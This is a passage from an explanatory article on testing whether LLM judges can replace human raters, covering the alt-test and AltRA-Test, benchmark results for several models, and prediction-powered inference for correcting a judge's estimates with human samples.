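Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On MT-Bench, none beat a single expert, even with the margin of 0.2. A lack of data may partly explain this result, since the raters had labelled only about 82 items each and most items had just two raters.

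For LGBTeen, experts answered ten questions about the support that people and language models offered to queer teenagers on Reddit. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts and passed, while the other four models failed. But results varied widely between questions. All six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four other questions, which tended to require more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

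Changing the prompt could also reverse a result. On random LGBTeen samples of 100 items and three raters, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate from 0.02 to 0.61 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. A pass therefore applies only to the model, prompt and criterion tested.

If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified raters and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than they do. This would suit a corpus like TICKS, in which one expert rated every counselling session. However, poor recruits will make the judge look good, and the test cannot prevent that.

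### The AltRA-Test for changing panels

Because the alt-test needs raters who each label many of the same items, Omar and colleagues published the AltRA-Test in November 2026 for sparse designs. Calderon, Reichart and Dror, who designed the alt-test, are among its authors. It needs at least three human labels per item but not the raters' identities, and it works as follows:

1. Draw as many items as the study has, at random and with replacement.
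2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

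The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of labels per panel, and c is the largest acceptable increase in disagreement, which is 0.1 by default. With panels of three, the default margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If human alpha is 0.28, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.208. The factor 3/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

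In a rough calculation from the suicide-risk study's published counts, replacing one clinician with GPT-4o would lower alpha from 0.765 to about 0.763. That drop of about 0.002 is well inside the margin of 0.024, though the decision would also depend on the resampling.

On the criterion of respecting the limits of AI, however, the clinicians' alpha was 0.74 and GPT-4o's alpha with their consensus was 0.56. The mixed panel's alpha would be at most about 0.62. That loss of 0.12 far exceeds the margin of 0.026, so a judge that looks acceptable on all five criteria combined would probably fail on one of the most important criteria.

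### Does the test accept the right judges?

Omar and colleagues first checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and controlled how often the raters and the judge made mistakes. With four labels and 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the raters passed in 98% of runs, and less accurate judges passed in about 1%. With four labels and 100 items, the more accurate judges still passed in 88% of runs. With two labels, they passed in only 82% of runs, even with 200 items.

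The results were the same whether each simulated rater labelled one item or all of them. When the researchers set the AltRA-Test and the alt-test to accept equally few bad judges, the AltRA-Test accepted more good ones, especially when there were few items. This is probably because it pools all the raters instead of running a separate test for each.

Real conversations seldom come with correct labels, so the best check of the test on real data uses photographs. CIFAR-10H has small images of animals and vehicles, each with a reference label and labels from many people. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people agree strongly, as they did here (alpha was 0.88), but people agree this strongly on few dialogue criteria.

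### Which judges passed on conversations

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of up to five prompts on the same items they used for the test, which gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

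Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer felt. Judges that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 110.

Three of the datasets are close to the subject of dialogue quality. DICES-350 contains conversations with a chatbot that 123 people rated for safety. In ConvAbuse, raters labelled how abusive conversations with AI systems were. MultiPref records which of two answers people preferred and how strongly. These are the alphas of panels that included six of the 11 text judges:

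| | DICES-350, default prompt | DICES-350, best prompt | MultiPref, default prompt | MultiPref, best prompt | ConvAbuse, default prompt | ConvAbuse, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lowest value inside the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
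| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On DICES-350, four judges passed with their best prompts: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B. On ConvAbuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna passed. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed on ConvAbuse because its result varied too much between resampled sets of items, even though its panels agreed slightly more on average than the human panels did.

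On MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, so its choices matched the raters' shared preferences better than a typical rater's did. The two GPT-5.6 models lowered alpha to 0.24 with the default prompt. This drop is within the margin on average, but a judge must stay within the margin in 95% of the repetitions.

The small open model Gemma 3 12B had the best result on DICES-350 and the worst of these six on ConvAbuse. A model's general strength seems to be a poor predictor of whether it can replace a rater on a particular task.

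A judge that passes against all raters together can also match some of them poorly. DICES-350 records each rater's age, education, gender and race, so the researchers could test 13 groups separately. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. These failures are weak evidence of a real difference, because all of them were narrow and a judge tested on 13 groups is more likely to fail at least one by chance.

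### Easier to pass when raters disagree

Both tests compare a judge with the raters in the study, so a poor judge can pass if those raters agree poorly. Suppose two labels are equally common and a judge chooses between them by flipping a coin. The judge matches any rater half the time. If the raters match each other 70% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40, the judge falls short by exactly the alt-test's expert margin of 0.2. If their kappa is lower, the judge is within the margin and will pass once there are enough items. With a kappa of 0.25, 500 items would usually be enough.

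Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting the raters' agreement. When it is low, they advise using a margin of 0.1 or less and labelling more items. The smaller margin helps because a judge that flips a coin then falls within it only if the raters' kappa is below 0.20. Labelling more items does not help rule out such a judge, because it makes any judge within the margin more likely to pass.

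They also write that disagreement between raters makes a pass less likely. This and the objection can both be true, depending on the size of the study. In a small study, noisy labels make it hard to show that the gap is below the margin. In a large study, the noise averages out, but the standard is still low.

The AltRA-Test is stricter, because alpha corrects for chance, but its margin also grows as human agreement falls. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, the mixed alpha is therefore one third human alpha and two thirds the judge's own alpha with humans. From this it is possible to calculate how weak a judge can be and still fall inside the margin:

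| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest alpha of the mixed panel | Lowest alpha between judge and humans | Judge's alpha as a share of human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 40% |
| 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.208 | 0.172 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 85% |
| 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 98% |

Omar and colleagues respond to this objection by recommending the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62–92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. The calculation behind the table supports this minimum, since a random judge falls within the margin only if human alpha is below 0.13.

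The floor excludes judges that rate at random, but a weak judge can still pass. When the human raters' alpha is 0.20, as in DICES-350, a judge can fall within the margin even if its agreement with them is less than half their agreement with each other.

The alt-test was more lenient on the same conversations, passing nine of the 11 judges on DICES-350 while the AltRA-Test passed four. One of the nine was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had lowered the panel's alpha from 0.20 to 0.10. But on a collection of ironic texts, the alt-test was stricter, passing no judges while the AltRA-Test passed nine.

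### A study that withheld its verdict

Redpine, a company that sells a search service for scientific papers, set much higher floors. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested whether the service improved a chatbot's answers to biomedical questions. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each answer stated the facts a good answer needed. Three experts with doctorates labelled a sample of the answers.

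The judge did well by the usual measures. It matched the expert majority on 90% of the facts that had one. Its average kappa with a single expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between experts. It also beat all three experts on the alt-test with the margin set to 0.2.

Before the experts began, however, Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided to call the judge adequate only if the experts agreed well enough with each other. They required an alpha of 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact, and 0.667 when a third label marked contradictions. The actual values were 0.53 and 0.49. They therefore described the judge as aligned with "a noisy panel" and did not conclude whether it was adequate.

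The decision is more credible because the company stood to gain from a favourable result and had set the rule in advance. Such minimums would rule out most dialogue research, though. Of the 20 datasets in the AltRA-Test study, 15 reach 0.2, but only five reach 0.667 and three reach 0.80. Among the conversation and preference data above, only ConvAbuse reaches 0.667.

A team that only wants a cheaper substitute for one more crowd worker needs a floor of 0.2, which makes it unlikely that a judge will pass with random labels. A floor of 0.80 is a condition for trusting the human labels themselves, and a team has good reason to adopt it if it wants to call its judge adequate for medical answers.

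### Errors that people and judges share

When the raters and the judge make the same mistake, such as overlooking a false booking confirmation, both tests count their agreement in the judge's favour.

The AltRA-Test can also penalize a judge for being right when raters make the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues simulated raters who tended to choose the same wrong label on an item. A more accurate judge passed the test in 91% of runs when it did not share this tendency, compared with 100% when it did. Omar and colleagues accept that every test based on human labels has this limitation.

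Both tests compare the judge with one rater, so a judge that passes can supply one of the three labels. Passing does not show that the judge can replace the whole panel, because the average of three experts is usually more reliable than a judge only as good as one of them.

Replacing all three raters with the same judge also means that any odd rule the judge follows affects every label instead of a third of them.

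### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Many teams don't need a replacement. They want to know an average, such as what share of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, or how much a new version improves on the old one. For this, they can let the judge label everything, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's figure. One such technique, introduced in 2023, is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

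corrected estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 conversations and calls 12% of them harmful. Clinicians label another 200, chosen at random from the same source, and the judge labels those too:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: harmful | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Clinician: safe | 4 | 162 | 166 |
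| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Clinicians labeled 17% of the sample harmful and the judge labeled 11% harmful, so the judge's figure is 6 percentage points too low on average. Adding 6 points to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of two terms. The judge's share contributes 0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000, or 0.00005. The differences between clinician and judge have a variance of 0.096, so they contribute 0.096 / 200, or 0.00048. The sum gives a 95% interval of 18% ± 4.5 points.

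| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 conversations | 12% | ±1.4 points |
| Clinicians alone, 200 conversations | 17% | ±5.2 points |
| Judge corrected with the clinicians' labels | 18% | ±4.5 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the clinicians' estimate. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 264 clinician labels, so with the judge, the team needed roughly 64 fewer labels.

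This judge would not need to pass a replacement test, because the clinicians' labels correct its average error. If it had labeled every conversation safe, the corrected estimate would be the clinicians' own 17%. Using a poor judge wastes effort but does not bias the result, as long as the sample is random.

### How much a correction gains

The gain depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's. If they correlate at r, then even an unlimited number of judge labels can narrow the interval by at most:

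largest reduction = 1 − √(1 − r²)

The four combined judges in the German counselling study correlated with experts at 0.49 to 0.60, which would make intervals at most 13–20% narrower. Halving the intervals would require a correlation of 0.87.

A weaker judge adds almost nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings in research on how AI affects occupations. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so a correction of this kind could narrow the interval by at most 4.3%. In practice, the main method gave wider intervals than the human labels alone at every sample size.

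In the same study, recalibrating a judge's scores so that their average matched people's reduced the average error to almost nothing. Predicting the same constant for every item, without using the judge, also did this. A small average error after recalibration is therefore no evidence that the judge can tell good items from bad ones.

### A correction that changed the conclusion

Dorm and Vesterbacka applied prediction-powered inference to their main result. By the judge's scoring, answers written with the company's search service included 10.0 percentage points more of the required facts than answers written with web search alone (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2, based on 179 questions). After correction with the experts' labels, the estimate rose to 15.5 points, but the interval widened to −1.9 to 33.0.

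The judge's result is clearly above zero, but the corrected interval includes zero. Dorm and Vesterbacka say that the experts agreed with the judge about the direction of the effect, and they rely on the judge's 179 questions for its size. That is a reasonable reading of the best estimates, but a reader who doubts the judge should take the corrected interval as the result.

The interval is so wide because of the questions the experts labelled. All three labelled a random core of 22, which happened to include many with a large improvement in the judge's scores. On those 22, the average improvement was 29.9 points in the judge's scores and 24.9 in the experts'. Simply applying this difference of −5.0 points would have lowered the overall estimate to 5.0.

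The researchers instead weighted the questions to represent all 179. The judge found no difference on 88 of them, and the experts labelled only two of those 88, so those two represented nearly half of the study. A better sample would include many more of the items on which a judge finds nothing, especially in studies of rare harms, because nobody can otherwise know what the judge missed.

### When corrections fail

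Some researchers correct a judge's figure with its error rates instead. Suppose a human-labelled sample shows that a judge flags 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If it flags 12% of new conversations, the estimated share of harmful ones is:

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

This works only if the error rates are the same in the new conversations. If the new set consists mostly of blatant cases, the judge will find more than 80% of them. It might flag 82% of the whole set, and the formula would then estimate that 103% are harmful.

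*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used a correction of this kind to estimate judges' accuracy on several subsets of a benchmark, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, which is impossible. The subsets were easier than the full collection the researchers had used to estimate the error rates. More labels of the same kind would not have solved this.

Teams that compare chatbots face a similar risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against estimating a judge's errors on one model's answers and applying the correction to another's. A judge might detect a curt dismissal of a user's feelings but miss a polite one. If the new chatbot is politer than the old one, a correction estimated on the old one will make the new one look better than it is. Each chatbot therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, so using a judge saves less human labelling.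 The paper also finds that corrected estimates can become unstable when the sample is small.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package for corrections based on prediction-powered inference, so researchers do not have to program these methods themselves. The paper's tests on real data used human labels for 5–40% of the items, and at least 15 items, always chosen at random. If a team labels only the conversations that users complained about, its sample is not random, and its correction could be wrong by any amount.

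A correction improves an average but does not change individual labels. In the example of 2,000 conversations, the team learns that about 18% are harmful, or roughly 360, but the judge has flagged only 240 of them. The correction does not identify the others. A developer who wants to send each harmful conversation to a clinician still depends on the judge's individual labels, so it matters how often the judge misses harm that a clinician would have caught.
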